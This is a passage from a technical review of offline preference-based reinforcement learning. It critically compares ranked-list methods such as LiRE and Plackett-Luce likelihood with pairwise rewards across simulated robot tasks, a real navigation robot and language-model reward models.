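Policy training took 250,000 updates, with a test of 50 attempts at the task every 5,000 updates. The published success rates average the last five tests from each of six runs with different random seeds.

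Five of the six rival methods learn from separate pairs:

- The standard method fits a per-step reward network with the Bradley–Terry loss.
- *Preference Transformer* uses a larger network that takes earlier steps into account.
- *OPRL* (Offline Preference-based Reward Learning) trains seven reward networks and asks about the pairs on which they disagree most.
- Inverse Preference Learning and Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization train a policy without a reward network.

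The sixth is the sequential form of SeqRank. The table shows success rates with 1,000 answers for the standard method, SeqRank and LiRE, and for IQL trained on the true reward.

| Task | True reward | Separate pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 93.4% | 17.1% | 46.6% | 89.1% |
| Button-press-topdown | 88.3% | 9.3% | 13.9% | 83.1% |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 81.5% |
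| Lever-pull | 98.5% | 50.9% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Sweep-into | 78.8% | 26.1% | 29.3% | 57.7% |
| Dial-turn | 75.4% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.9% |
| Drawer-open | 100.0% | 96.5% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Sweep | 98.3% | 90.8% | 74.9% | 75.9% |
| Average | 86.1% | 43.8% | 54.0% | 82.9% |

LiRE did best on seven of the eight tasks, and its average came close to that of training on the true reward. None of the other four methods averaged more than 43%. On the eighth task, sweep, LiRE reached 75.9% and the standard method 90.8%. Choi and colleagues point out that LiRE's best policy during training was competitive on sweep, but this helps little offline, where nobody can try out 50 policies on the robot to find the best one.

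On the wall task, in which the arm has to get past a wall to reach the button, policies trained on LiRE's reward did much better than those trained on the true reward. This is possible because the "true" reward is a hand-built formula for guiding the arm, while the test counts only whether the arm completes the task, so a reward with differently spaced values can guide training better.

Doubling the number of answers from 500 to 1,000 raised the standard method's average only from 40.4% to 43.8%, so a shortage of answers doesn't seem to have been its main problem.

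### The list or the score function?

The standard method uses the exponential score function, while LiRE uses the linear one. Choi and colleagues also tested the other two combinations with 500 answers, and repeated three of the four with 5,000 passes through the pairs instead of the usual 300. The table shows the success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

| Score function | Passes | Separate pairs | Ranked lists | Gain from lists |
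|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 300 | 40.4% | 45.9% | 5.4 points |
| Linear | 300 | 53.7% | 74.8% | 21.2 points |
| Exponential | 5,000 | 56.7% | 74.6% | 17.8 points |
| Linear | 5,000 | not reported | 81.0% | unknown |

At the usual training length, using lists alone adds only about 5 points and using the linear score function alone adds 13. Using both adds 34, more than the sum of their separate gains. The linear function also improved learning in a separate online experiment with ordinary pairs, on the four tasks that Choi and colleagues tried. But it brought no gain to Preference Transformer or Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization, and it lowered SeqRank's success on the lever task from over 95% to 74.3%.

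The 21-point gain from lists under the linear function is very uneven. It comes almost entirely from four tasks:

| Task | Separate pairs, linear | Ranked lists, linear |
|---|---|---|
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 8.3% | 79.1% |
| Box-close | 11.3% | 51.5% |
| Button-press-topdown | 36.9% | 67.2% |
| Lever-pull | 70.2% | 95.7% |

On the other four tasks, the difference is at most 2.2 points in either direction. The wall task accounts for 42% of the total gain, and without it the average gain from lists falls to 14 points. The gain on that task required both changes, since lists with the exponential function reached only 1.3% there.

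### How much of the gain is extra training?

With 5,000 passes and the exponential function, lists beat pairs by about 18 points on average. Box-close improved most, from 31.8% to 83.1%. The button task gained 35 points, sweep-into 24, dial-turn 17 and the wall task 11, while the other three tasks changed by less than 4. At this training length, most of the gain that earlier seemed to come from the linear function comes from using lists. Switching to the linear function with lists adds only another 6.5 points.

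But each pass through the lists includes about twelve updates, compared with one for separate pairs, so the totals are very different:

| Data | Passes | Updates | Average success (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 300 | 300 | 40.4% |
| Ranked lists | 300 | about 3,600 | 45.9% |
| Separate pairs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 56.7% |
| Ranked lists | 5,000 | about 60,000 | 74.6% |

The two middle rows are the closest to an equal amount of training, and in them the separate pairs did better by 11 points. The pairs were ahead on six of the eight tasks, level on drawer-open and behind on dial-turn. They had about 1.4 times as many updates, but the lists have no visible advantage in this range.

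No experiment trains on separate pairs for 60,000 updates. With that much training, the pairs might perform as well as the lists, or the network might memorise 500 answers and get worse. Until somebody runs this experiment, the 18 points are best read as the combined effect of the lists and twelve times as much training. The table also has no result for separate pairs with the linear function and 5,000 passes, which would show whether lists still help when both the score function and the training suit the pairs.

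The 81.0% average for lists with the linear function is also somewhat uncertain, because the results for the two button tasks are identical, at 77.27% with a standard deviation of 13.52, which looks like a copying error. The OpenReview copy of Choi and colleagues' paper repeats the same value. If one of the two figures is off by eight points, the average is off by one.

The error would matter most if it affected the wall task, because without that task the linear function improves results from the lists by only 1.6 points. Choi and colleagues write that the linear function significantly improved performance on the wall task, so the correct figure is presumably well above the exponential function's 36.8%. On box-close, after long training, the linear function reached 76.6%, slightly below the exponential function's 83.1%.

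### Do 200 answers in a list beat 1,000 separate ones?

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, LiRE averaged 66.1% with 200 answers, while the standard method averaged 43.8% with 1,000. LiRE did worse only on the sweep task. But the two methods also used different score functions, so these results don't establish that an answer in a list is as useful as five separate ones.

The paper's other results allow a fairer comparison because both methods use the linear function. Training on separate pairs averaged 53.7% with 500 answers, and LiRE averaged 12 points more with less than half as many answers. But nearly all of that lead comes from box-close (60.3% against 11.3%) and the wall task (53.3% against 8.3%). On four other tasks, the two methods were within 4 points of each other. LiRE led by 11 points on lever-pull and trailed by 10 on sweep-into.

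The results also vary a lot from one experiment to another. LiRE did better on box-close with 200 answers (60.3%) than with 500 (51.5%), which is hard to explain except by chance. When Choi and colleagues varied the number of answers on three tasks, LiRE outperformed the true reward on the wall task with only 100 answers. With 200 answers, however, it reached 53.3%, slightly below the true reward's 56.3%.

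### Ranked lists and SeqRank

SeqRank also orders several segments, but in much shorter lists. If longer lists help, LiRE should beat SeqRank when both use the same score function.

With the exponential function, 300 passes and 500 answers, LiRE did worse than SeqRank, averaging 45.9% against 50.3%. The whole difference comes from lever-pull, where LiRE reached 57.9% and SeqRank 95.7%. On the other seven tasks, the averages are nearly equal, at 44.1% for LiRE and 43.8% for SeqRank.

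With the linear function, LiRE scored 74.8% against SeqRank's 61.8% with 500 answers, and 82.9% against 67.5% with 1,000. The wall task again accounts for more than half of the lead at 500 answers. SeqRank is still better on sweep, where it reached 94.3% with 1,000 answers and LiRE reached 75.9%.

SeqRank's average under the linear function is between those of separate pairs (53.7%) and LiRE (74.8%). Choi and colleagues attribute this to the length of the lists. But the number of updates per pass rises in the same order, from one for separate pairs to about three for SeqRank and twelve for LiRE, so the extra updates may explain part of these differences too.

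### Other recordings and other robots

The eight main datasets come from policies in the middle of training. Choi and colleagues built a second kind of dataset for three tasks by mixing 600 recordings of very different quality. A scripted expert produced 50, and 50 more show the expert with the object and goal in different places. Another 100 show experts performing other tasks. In 200 the arm moves at random, and in the last 200 it switches between expert and random actions with equal probability.

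| Task, 1,000 answers | True reward | Separate pairs | SeqRank | Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 65.0% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Sweep | 85.3% | 50.0% | 68.5% | 14.3% | 73.0% |
| Hammer | 65.0% | 8.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | 41.7% |

LiRE beat separate pairs on all three tasks, including sweep, where it had lost before. But the method without a reward network, which was the weakest on the main benchmark, did considerably better than LiRE on box-close. LiRE's results on hammer were unstable. Its average fell from 50.2% with 500 answers to 41.7% with 1,000, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

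A third set of experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies have to hop or walk. All the methods that learned from preferences used the linear score function, so the comparison avoids the main confound in the benchmark. The table gives the total true reward per episode after training with 500 answers.

| Task | Zero reward | Separate pairs | SeqRank | LiRE | True reward |
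|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-hop | 18.9 | 54.0 | 80.8 | 99.1 | 158.0 |
| Walker-walk | 189.6 | 677.4 | 698.8 | 822.3 | 839.6 |
| Humanoid-walk | 60.4 | 84.4 | 80.7 | 104.1 | 250.9 |

On walker-walk, LiRE covers 97% of the distance from zero reward to true reward, compared with 75% for separate pairs. On hopper-hop, the figures are 58% and 25%. On humanoid-walk, the hardest of the three bodies to control, they are 23% and 13%. These are some of the best results for ranked lists because the gain appears on all three tasks. The difference in the number of updates probably applies here as well.

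### Answers from a person

Choi and colleagues also tested three methods with human answers, using a new set of recordings of the button task. One of the researchers answered 200 questions for each method, and the answers for LiRE formed two lists.

| Score function | Separate pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38.0% | 40.9% | 78.3% |
| Linear | 43.3% | 74.1% | 90.7% |

The gains seem to have different causes here. Under the exponential function, lists alone add 40 points, compared with only 3 on the same kind of task when the program gave the answers. The linear function, which had a large effect in the main benchmark, adds 5 points for separate pairs and 12 for lists. The recordings also differ, so the human answers may not explain the change.

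This result is encouraging for LiRE, but the test was very small. It used one task and one annotator, who had a stake in the method and almost certainly knew which method was in use, since LiRE shows the same new segment several times in a row. Each method had only one set of answers, and the 200 separate pairs or the two lists could have been unusually good or bad by chance. The published standard deviations, such as 25.7 points for separate pairs with the linear function, measure variation between training runs on those same answers, not how much the results would change if the annotator started again or someone else answered.

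### Independent tests

Other groups have since compared their own methods with LiRE. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran LiRE on Choi and colleagues' recordings of eight tasks, six of them from the original benchmark. They used IQL, 100 or 200 answers and five random seeds.

LiRE beat the standard method on six of the eight tasks at both budgets and lost on drawer-open and lever-pull. It averaged 54.2% against 45.2% with 100 answers, and 56.1% against 42.5% with 200. Gao and colleagues therefore also found an advantage for LiRE, but it was 9 to 14 points, far less than the 34 in the original comparison at 500 answers. In the original experiments, using the linear function with separate pairs improved results by at least as much. Gao and colleagues didn't test that combination, so we can't tell from their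 results whether the lists contributed anything.

For the six shared tasks, the two papers can be compared directly at 200 answers.

| Task | LiRE, Choi and colleagues | LiRE, Gao and colleagues | Separate pairs, Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 60.3% | 25.6% | 2.0% |
| Sweep | 76.9% | 28.4% | 23.2% |
| Sweep-into | 39.3% | 56.0% | 24.8% |
| Dial-turn | 80.7% | 50.4% | 44.0% |
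| Drawer-open | 99.9% | 90.0% | 94.8% |
| Lever-pull | 81.5% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Average | 73.1% | 57.3% | 47.3% |

LiRE's average is 16 points lower in the later paper, and its scores on individual tasks are sometimes much higher and sometimes much lower. Differences in settings could easily cause this.

The results on lever-pull are the most puzzling, and the large gain from lists there looks unreliable. Gao and colleagues report 98.0% for the standard method with only 100 answers, while Choi and colleagues report 50.5% with 500. The original paper also gives two figures for OPRL with the exponential function on this task, 54.7% in the main results and 96.0% in a later comparison.

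Gao and colleagues' own method tackles a problem that ranked lists leave open, which is how to find the steps that made a segment good. When they plotted the standard method's estimated reward within segments of the box-close task, it was almost flat, while the true reward changed a great deal. Their method needs one recording of an expert. For every step t in a compared segment, it finds the most similar step in that recording and turns the distance dₜ between the two into a weight:

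wₜ = exp(−dₜ / τ) / Σ exp(−dₖ / τ)

The constant τ determines how strongly the weights favour expert-like steps. With τ = 1, distances of 0, 1 and 2 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted sum of the step rewards then replaces the ordinary sum in the Bradley–Terry formula. With separate pairs and the exponential function, this method beat LiRE on seven of eight tasks with 100 answers and on six with 200. The comparison is somewhat unequal because LiRE had no expert recording. But where such a recording exists, using it may help more than arranging the answers into lists.

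Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, tested LiRE with a less cooperative simulated annotator. It skips a question if the true rewards of the two segments differ by less than

ε · H · r̄

where H is the segment length and r̄ the average reward per step. They set ε to 0.5 or 0.7. For 25-step segments with an average reward of 5, Choi and colleagues' tie threshold of 12.5 corresponds to ε = 0.1, so this annotator is much less discriminating. With ε = 0.5, it skipped about half of the randomly drawn questions on two Meta-World tasks and nearly two thirds on a third.

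LiRE is poorly suited to an annotator who refuses to compare segments of similar quality. Its binary search leads towards such comparisons, and if the annotator skips one, there is no basis for choosing which half of the list to search next. The table gives the success rates from Mu and colleagues, averaged over six seeds and seven Meta-World tasks.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, standard | 25.4% | 22.8% |
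| LiRE | 37.2% | 32.8% |
| Separate pairs chosen by disagreement (OPRL) | 45.7% | 40.3% |
| CLARIFY | 57.8% | 54.6% |

LiRE again beat the standard method, but it did worse than OPRL, which chooses pairs by disagreement, on six of the seven tasks at ε = 0.5 and on four at ε = 0.7. On two walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, LiRE beat OPRL at both settings. CLARIFY, which learns to choose pairs that the annotator can tell apart, did best on nearly all the tasks. When annotators can't judge close pairs, choosing the pairs well may therefore matter more than connecting them in a list.

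The two independent tests gave opposite results on one task, pulling a handle sideways. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, LiRE doubled the standard method's success rate, from 30.0% to 61.2% with 100 answers. In Mu and colleagues' experiments at ε = 0.5, the standard method succeeded 79.7% of the time and LiRE 52.1%, with a standard deviation of 34 points for LiRE. The different annotators may explain part of this, but confirming a difference on a single task would take many more than five or six runs.

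LiRE's data has also become a benchmark for methods that don't use rankings. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same data and tie threshold, with randomly drawn pairs.

### Very few answers, and rankings from a model

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use only ten labelled pairs. A ranked list would help little with so few labels. If no segments tie, ten comparisons guarantee a ranking of only five segments, which gives ten pairs, the same number the annotator could have judged directly.

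Luu and colleagues get additional pairs by matching unlabelled segments to similar labelled ones. A pretrained video model first converts each segment into a list of numbers that describes what happens in it. If two unlabelled segments resemble the winner and the loser of a labelled pair, the matching algorithm gives them the same preference. The Meta-World experiments use 50,000 unlabelled pairs in this way, whereas LiRE's inferred pairs involve only segments that an annotator has seen. Labels produced by matching therefore also depend on the video model's measure of similarity, which can be wrong even when every human answer is right.

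Rankings can also come from a model instead of a person. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a vision-language model ranks three, four or five images of a robot arm by how far the task has progressed. The experiment compares rankings with pairs, but the policy learns online, so the results are only weak evidence about fixed datasets. The best policy trained on rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss succeeded in 86% of attempts. A reward learned from rankings gave the highest success rate in two of the three tasks, and one learned from pairs did so in the third.

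This isn't strong evidence for rankings. The experiment has six versions with rankings (three lengths, each with two losses) and two with pairs. If all eight were equally good, a version with rankings would still come first by chance in three quarters of the tasks, or 2.25 out of three on average.

### A real robot

Most of this research takes place in simulation, but in *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) used the Plackett–Luce model to learn a reward offline for a wheeled robot that navigates by camera. They labelled about 107,000 images from recordings of people steering robots around a university campus, and added about 33,000 images of their own, mostly from recordings cut off shortly before a collision or other unsafe behaviour.

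No person ranks anything in HALO. A program produces the rankings in four steps:

1. An annotator looks at the camera image and answers five yes-or-no questions. Can the robot turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and is it in danger or behaving badly? The answers carry over to the following images until the scene changes.
2. The program takes the human driver's speed v\* and turning rate ω\* as the reference action. If the annotator has reported danger, it uses a correction instead, typically a slower speed and a sharp turn.
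3. It lists other possible actions around the reference and scores each one by exp(−|v − v\*| / τᵥ) · exp(−|ω − ω\*| / τ_ω), up to a constant. The annotator's answers determine the two values of τ, and thus how quickly the score falls as an action moves away from the reference.
4. It ranks the actions by score, with the reference first, and trains the reward network on this ranking with the Plackett–Luce loss.

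This turns a few yes-or-no answers into a long ranking, but most of the order comes from the assumption that actions closer to the driver's are better. To infer pairs, LiRE assumes only that preferences are transitive, which is a much weaker assumption.

Seneviratne and colleagues trained policies with IQL and tested them on a real robot in three places, with ten attempts in each. They compared these policies with IQL trained on a hand-built reward that used distances from a laser scanner, and with a classical planner that used the same scanner.

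| Place | IQL with HALO reward | IQL with hand-built reward | Classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk with pedestrians | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pavement in low light | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Hallway with glass walls | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The difference at the crosswalk could easily be chance, but the differences in the other two places are too large for that. The glass hallway is a hard test for the planner because the laser scanner fails to detect the walls.

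The offline algorithm mattered about as much as the reward. A policy trained on the same HALO reward with another algorithm, TD3-BC, succeeded in only 1, 7 and 1 of its ten attempts in the three places. Some versions of the model saved during training did better outdoors, and others did better around people indoors. The robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view.

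Seneviratne and colleagues provide evidence that a reward learned offline with a ranking loss can guide a real robot. They didn't train a Bradley–Terry reward on the same data, so their results don't show whether learning from pairs would have worked as well.

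## Given the same rankings, does a listwise loss beat a pairwise loss?

No experiment so far shows that a listwise loss reliably beats a pairwise loss when both use the same rankings. A fair test would train one reward network on whole rankings and another on the pairs in those rankings, keeping everything else the same. Few researchers have run such a test on robot tasks, and their experiments are too small to detect the modest advantage that theory predicts for the listwise Plackett–Luce likelihood.

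### LiRE with a listwise loss

Choi and colleagues trained LiRE's reward networks on ranked lists with either a pairwise or a listwise loss. The listwise loss is the ListNet-style loss with target scores set by rank. The table shows the success rates of the resulting policies.

| Task | Listwise, 500 answers | Pairwise, 500 answers | Listwise, 1,000 answers | Pairwise, 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
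| Button-press-topdown | 53.1% | 67.2% | 55.7% | 83.1% |
| Box-close | 55.1% | 51.5% | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Dial-turn | 63.9% | 79.1% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Sweep | 99.5% | 77.5% | 99.1% | 75.9% |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 17.7% | 79.1% | 23.9% | 81.5% |
| Sweep-into | 63.5% | 49.1% | 62.6% | 57.7% |
| Drawer-open | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Lever-pull | 84.5% | 95.7% | 83.8% | 99.5% |
| Average | 67.0% | 74.8% | 70.1% | 82.9% |

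The pairwise loss did better on average, but with 500 answers nearly all of its lead came from the wall task. Without that task, the listwise loss averaged 74.0% and the pairwise loss 74.2%. With 1,000 answers, the pairwise loss led even without the wall task, 83.1% to 76.7%. The listwise loss won clearly on sweep, the only task where LiRE had done worse than the standard method, and by a smaller margin on sweep-into.

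Choi and colleagues also describe the pairwise loss as more stable, but their standard deviations don't really support this. With 500 answers, the average standard deviation over the eight tasks is 9.1 points for the listwise loss and 12.2 for the pairwise loss. With 1,000 answers, it is 7.3 for the listwise loss and 6.5 for the pairwise loss.

The experiment provides little evidence about the Plackett–Luce likelihood, which needs no target scores. Choi and colleagues used evenly spaced targets, whereas the pairwise loss with the linear score function puts the lower ranks close together and spreads out the top ones. They therefore changed the spacing of the rewards along with the loss. The Plackett–Luce likelihood would probably space the rewards as the pairwise loss does.

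The spacing of rewards may explain why ListNet failed on the wall task. Ranked lists with the pairwise loss also failed there (1.3%) under the exponential score function, which spaces rewards almost evenly. But the exponential function also did badly on sweep-into (24.9%), where ListNet did well, so spacing can't be the whole explanation.

The amount of data per training step differs as well. A listwise step uses ten segments, while a pairwise step uses a batch of 512 pairs. (Choi and colleagues credit ListNet to Xia and colleagues, whose own method was ListMLE.)

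### Plackett–Luce against rank breaking

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs made the more direct comparison in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. They trained one reward network with the Plackett–Luce likelihood and another with rank breaking, both on rankings of three to five images by the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each network scored single images instead of segments.

The policy learned online over 200 rounds of 500 steps. In the first 18 rounds, the arm only explored. In each of the other 182, it made one attempt at the task, and the program then drew four random groups of images from everything recorded so far and had the model rank each group, for a total of 728 rankings per run. Each version had five runs with different random seeds, and the table gives the average success rate over 20 test attempts at the end of each run.

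| Task | K | Plackett–Luce | Rank breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Drawer Open | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Drawer Open | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Door Close | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Door Close | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Door Close | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Button Press | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Button Press | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Button Press | 5 | 26% | 7% |

Rank breaking did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54.1%, against 52.4% for Plackett–Luce. The only difference with p < 0.05 was on Button Press with K = 5, where Plackett–Luce scored 26% and rank breaking scored 7% (p = 0.045). But if the two losses were equally good, nine independent tests would still produce at least one such difference 37% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests raises the p-value to 0.405.

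This result looks like a failure of rank breaking in one setting, since ordinary pairs reached 38% on the same task, well above both. Katkuri and colleagues instead cautiously treat it as evidence for keeping the whole ranking in the loss.

### What five runs can detect

The results varied widely between runs. On Door Close with K = 5, the five policies trained with rank breaking succeeded in 10%, 25%, 100%, 100% and 0% of attempts. Using the same seeds for both losses didn't help much, because two runs with the same seed could still end very differently.

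In the published results for each run, the difference in results between the two losses on the same seed has a standard deviation of about 38 points. By a rough calculation, the average difference over five seeds must reach about 47 points to be significant at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points would take about 115 seeds.

Pooling the nine comparisons gives a somewhat more precise estimate. Rank breaking leads by 1.7 points on average, with a margin of error of about 12 points if the comparisons are independent. A large general advantage for either loss on these tasks is therefore unlikely, but the comparisons could easily miss an advantage of 5 points.

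### Pairs, queries and the choice of images

Katkuri and colleagues also tested two methods that learn from separate pairs. In the simpler one, the vision-language model chose the better of two images. In *RL-VLM-F*, an older method, the model described and compared the two images in one call and chose between them in a second, so this method needed twice as many calls.

| Method | Calls per run | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
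|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, one call each | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F, two calls per pair | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| True reward | 0 | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Separate pairs averaged 55.3%, slightly more than either ranking loss. A ranking takes one call, as a simple pair does, but the model has to process more images.

In a smaller experiment on Drawer Open, the program collected only one ranking of three images per round, or 182 per run. Plackett–Luce then averaged 49% and rank breaking 55%. Katkuri and colleagues point out that Plackett–Luce matched or beat RL-VLM-F on two of the five seeds with an eighth of the calls. Its average, though, was 43 points lower. They didn't test separate pairs with 182 calls, so we can't tell whether a ranking is a better use of one call than a pair.

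The choice of images mattered much more than the choice of loss. Random groups often contain images that look nearly alike, so Katkuri and colleagues also tried groups that showed different stages of the task. With one ranking of three images per round, this raised Plackett–Luce's success rate on Drawer Open from 27% to 93% over three seeds. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because those three seeds had done badly with random images, while the other two had reached 85% and 80%. Compared with the average of all five seeds on random images, the improvement is still 44 points.

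On Door Close, going from one ranking per round to five also raised the average over three seeds from 25% to 62%, with the same diverse selection. Nearly all of that gain came from one seed, which went from 0% to 100%.

### Speed and accuracy in M-AUPO

Lee and colleagues found that rank breaking was faster and more accurate than the Plackett–Luce loss in M-AUPO, their algorithm for choosing which answers an annotator should rank. In their simulation with rankings of five answers, the policy chosen after 200 rounds fell short of the best one by 0.02 with rank breaking and by 0.04 with the Plackett–Luce loss.

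That difference is close to the noise. One comparison method always shows the annotator two answers, and for two answers the listwise and pairwise losses are identical. Its shortfall still differed between the two sets of runs, at 0.13 in one and 0.14 in the other.

Rank breaking was faster than the Plackett–Luce loss. The 200 rounds took 1.10 seconds with rank breaking and 2.71 seconds with Plackett–Luce for K = 5, and 1.31 and 6.89 seconds for K = 10. The difference arises when M-AUPO selects the answers, because under the Plackett–Luce loss it has to average over the possible rankings of each candidate set. Lee and colleagues approximated this average with five random rankings. Rank breaking doesn't need the average, and they credit its better accuracy to the absence of this approximation error.

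Neither explanation applies to a fixed dataset, where the program has nothing left to select. The fitting step in M-AUPO takes more computation with rank breaking, because the program updates its estimate after every pair. The computation per ranking grows with K³, compared with K² for Plackett–Luce. Lee and colleagues used only rank breaking in their experiments with real questions and answers, so those experiments don't compare the losses.

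### Rankings of language-model replies

InstructGPT's reward model, the best-known one trained on rankings, uses rank breaking, splitting each ranking into all its pairs (*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, 2025). Annotators ranked four to nine replies to each prompt.

OpenAI put all the pairs from one ranking into the same batch because shuffling them into one large dataset made the network overfit within a single pass. Each reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, and shuffling spreads those pairs over different batches, so the network trains on the same reply up to eight times per pass. Keeping the pairs together gives one combined update and saves computation, since the network scores each of the nine replies once instead of computing 72 scores, two for each of the 36 pairs. Choi and colleagues' much smaller networks, trained on error-free answers, didn't show this problem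 and generally benefited from more passes.

Few of the more recent studies on language models isolate the effect of the loss. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (2026) comes closest, comparing several losses for scoring written explanations. ListNet, a listwise method, beat RankNet, a pairwise method that uses the same logistic loss as Bradley–Terry. The rank correlation with the correct order (Kendall's tau, where 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.589 for ListNet and 0.512 for RankNet on one validation set, and 0.567 and 0.489 on another.

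This is the best result for a listwise loss, but it is again for ListNet, not the Plackett–Luce likelihood. If ListNet's target scores reflect graded judgements of quality, they contain information about how much better one explanation is than another, and RankNet ignores that information.

In the same experiments, ListNet's scores had a range of 0.889, compared with 0.428 for RankNet. The paper counts the wider range as an advantage for later reinforcement learning, but that alone is a weak argument because doubling RankNet's scores would give nearly the same range.

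Other studies change more than the loss:

- *RewardAnything* (2025) reports lower accuracy after converting ranked training data into pairs. Its reward model writes out its judgements, so the conversion also changes what the model reads and writes during training.
- *You Only Judge Once* (2026) replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a cross-entropy loss, but also builds a new network that reads all the replies together and scores them in one pass.
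- *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains a language model directly on people's top two choices, using a different ranking model from the Mallows family. With about 40% of the data, it matched *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a pairwise method without a separate reward model, trained on everything. The data and the model of choice both changed. Training on top-two choices also took 3.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for pairs.

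*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) correctly states that the Plackett–Luce loss is strictly more informative than any single pair from the same list. But rank breaking uses every pair in the list, so this is no reason to prefer the Plackett–Luce loss over rank breaking.

### Why the theoretical advantage is hard to see

In theory, the likelihood has only a small advantage for short rankings. By the earlier calculation with equally good segments, rank breaking would need about 4% more rankings to match the likelihood's accuracy for K = 3, and about 9% more for K = 5. With the same number of rankings, rank breaking's estimation error for K = 5 would be about 4% larger.

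Katkuri and colleagues' results suggest that a 9% difference in information is unlikely to have a visible effect on a policy. By the same calculation, a ranking of five is worth about 5.4 separate comparisons, so the network trained on rankings had roughly five times as much information as the one trained on the same number of pairs, but it didn't produce better policies.

LiRE's lists are long enough for the listwise loss to have a larger advantage, but the theory assumes that the annotator makes random errors following the Plackett–Luce model. Choi and colleagues' simulated annotator makes no errors, so the listwise loss can't gain an advantage by averaging them out more efficiently than the pairwise loss.

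The vision-language model makes errors, but probably not the kind assumed. Katkuri and colleagues prompt it for a complete ranking "even if differences are subtle". If four of five images show a closed drawer, much of the order is arbitrary, and several images may be near-copies from the same attempt. In the earlier example, indistinguishable copies biased the rewards estimated from the likelihood but not those from rank breaking.

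Researchers can also try to make the likelihood less sensitive to wrong rankings. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* does this for language models by training against the worst possible error in each ranking. This worst case is easy to find because the least likely order under the current model runs from the lowest score to the highest.

The efficiency theorem also assumes that each estimate minimises its loss exactly, but a neural network stops training after a limited number of updates. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the program stores a ranking of five items as one training example for Plackett–Luce and as ten for rank breaking. Both methods use batches of 40 and at most 25 passes. If the batch size counts stored examples, rank breaking gets about ten times as many updates per pass, much as ranked lists got more updates than separate pairs in LiRE's comparison.

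Extra updates can also hurt performance. Katkuri and colleagues hold back 20% of the preferences and stop training when the network no longer improves on them. If that 20% is drawn at random from the stored examples, pairs from the same ranking end up in both the training and held-out sets, and training stops too late to prevent overfitting. A ranking of five yields the most overlapping pairs, so this might be why rank breaking fell to 7% on Button Press, though it reached 89% on Drawer Open with the same K.
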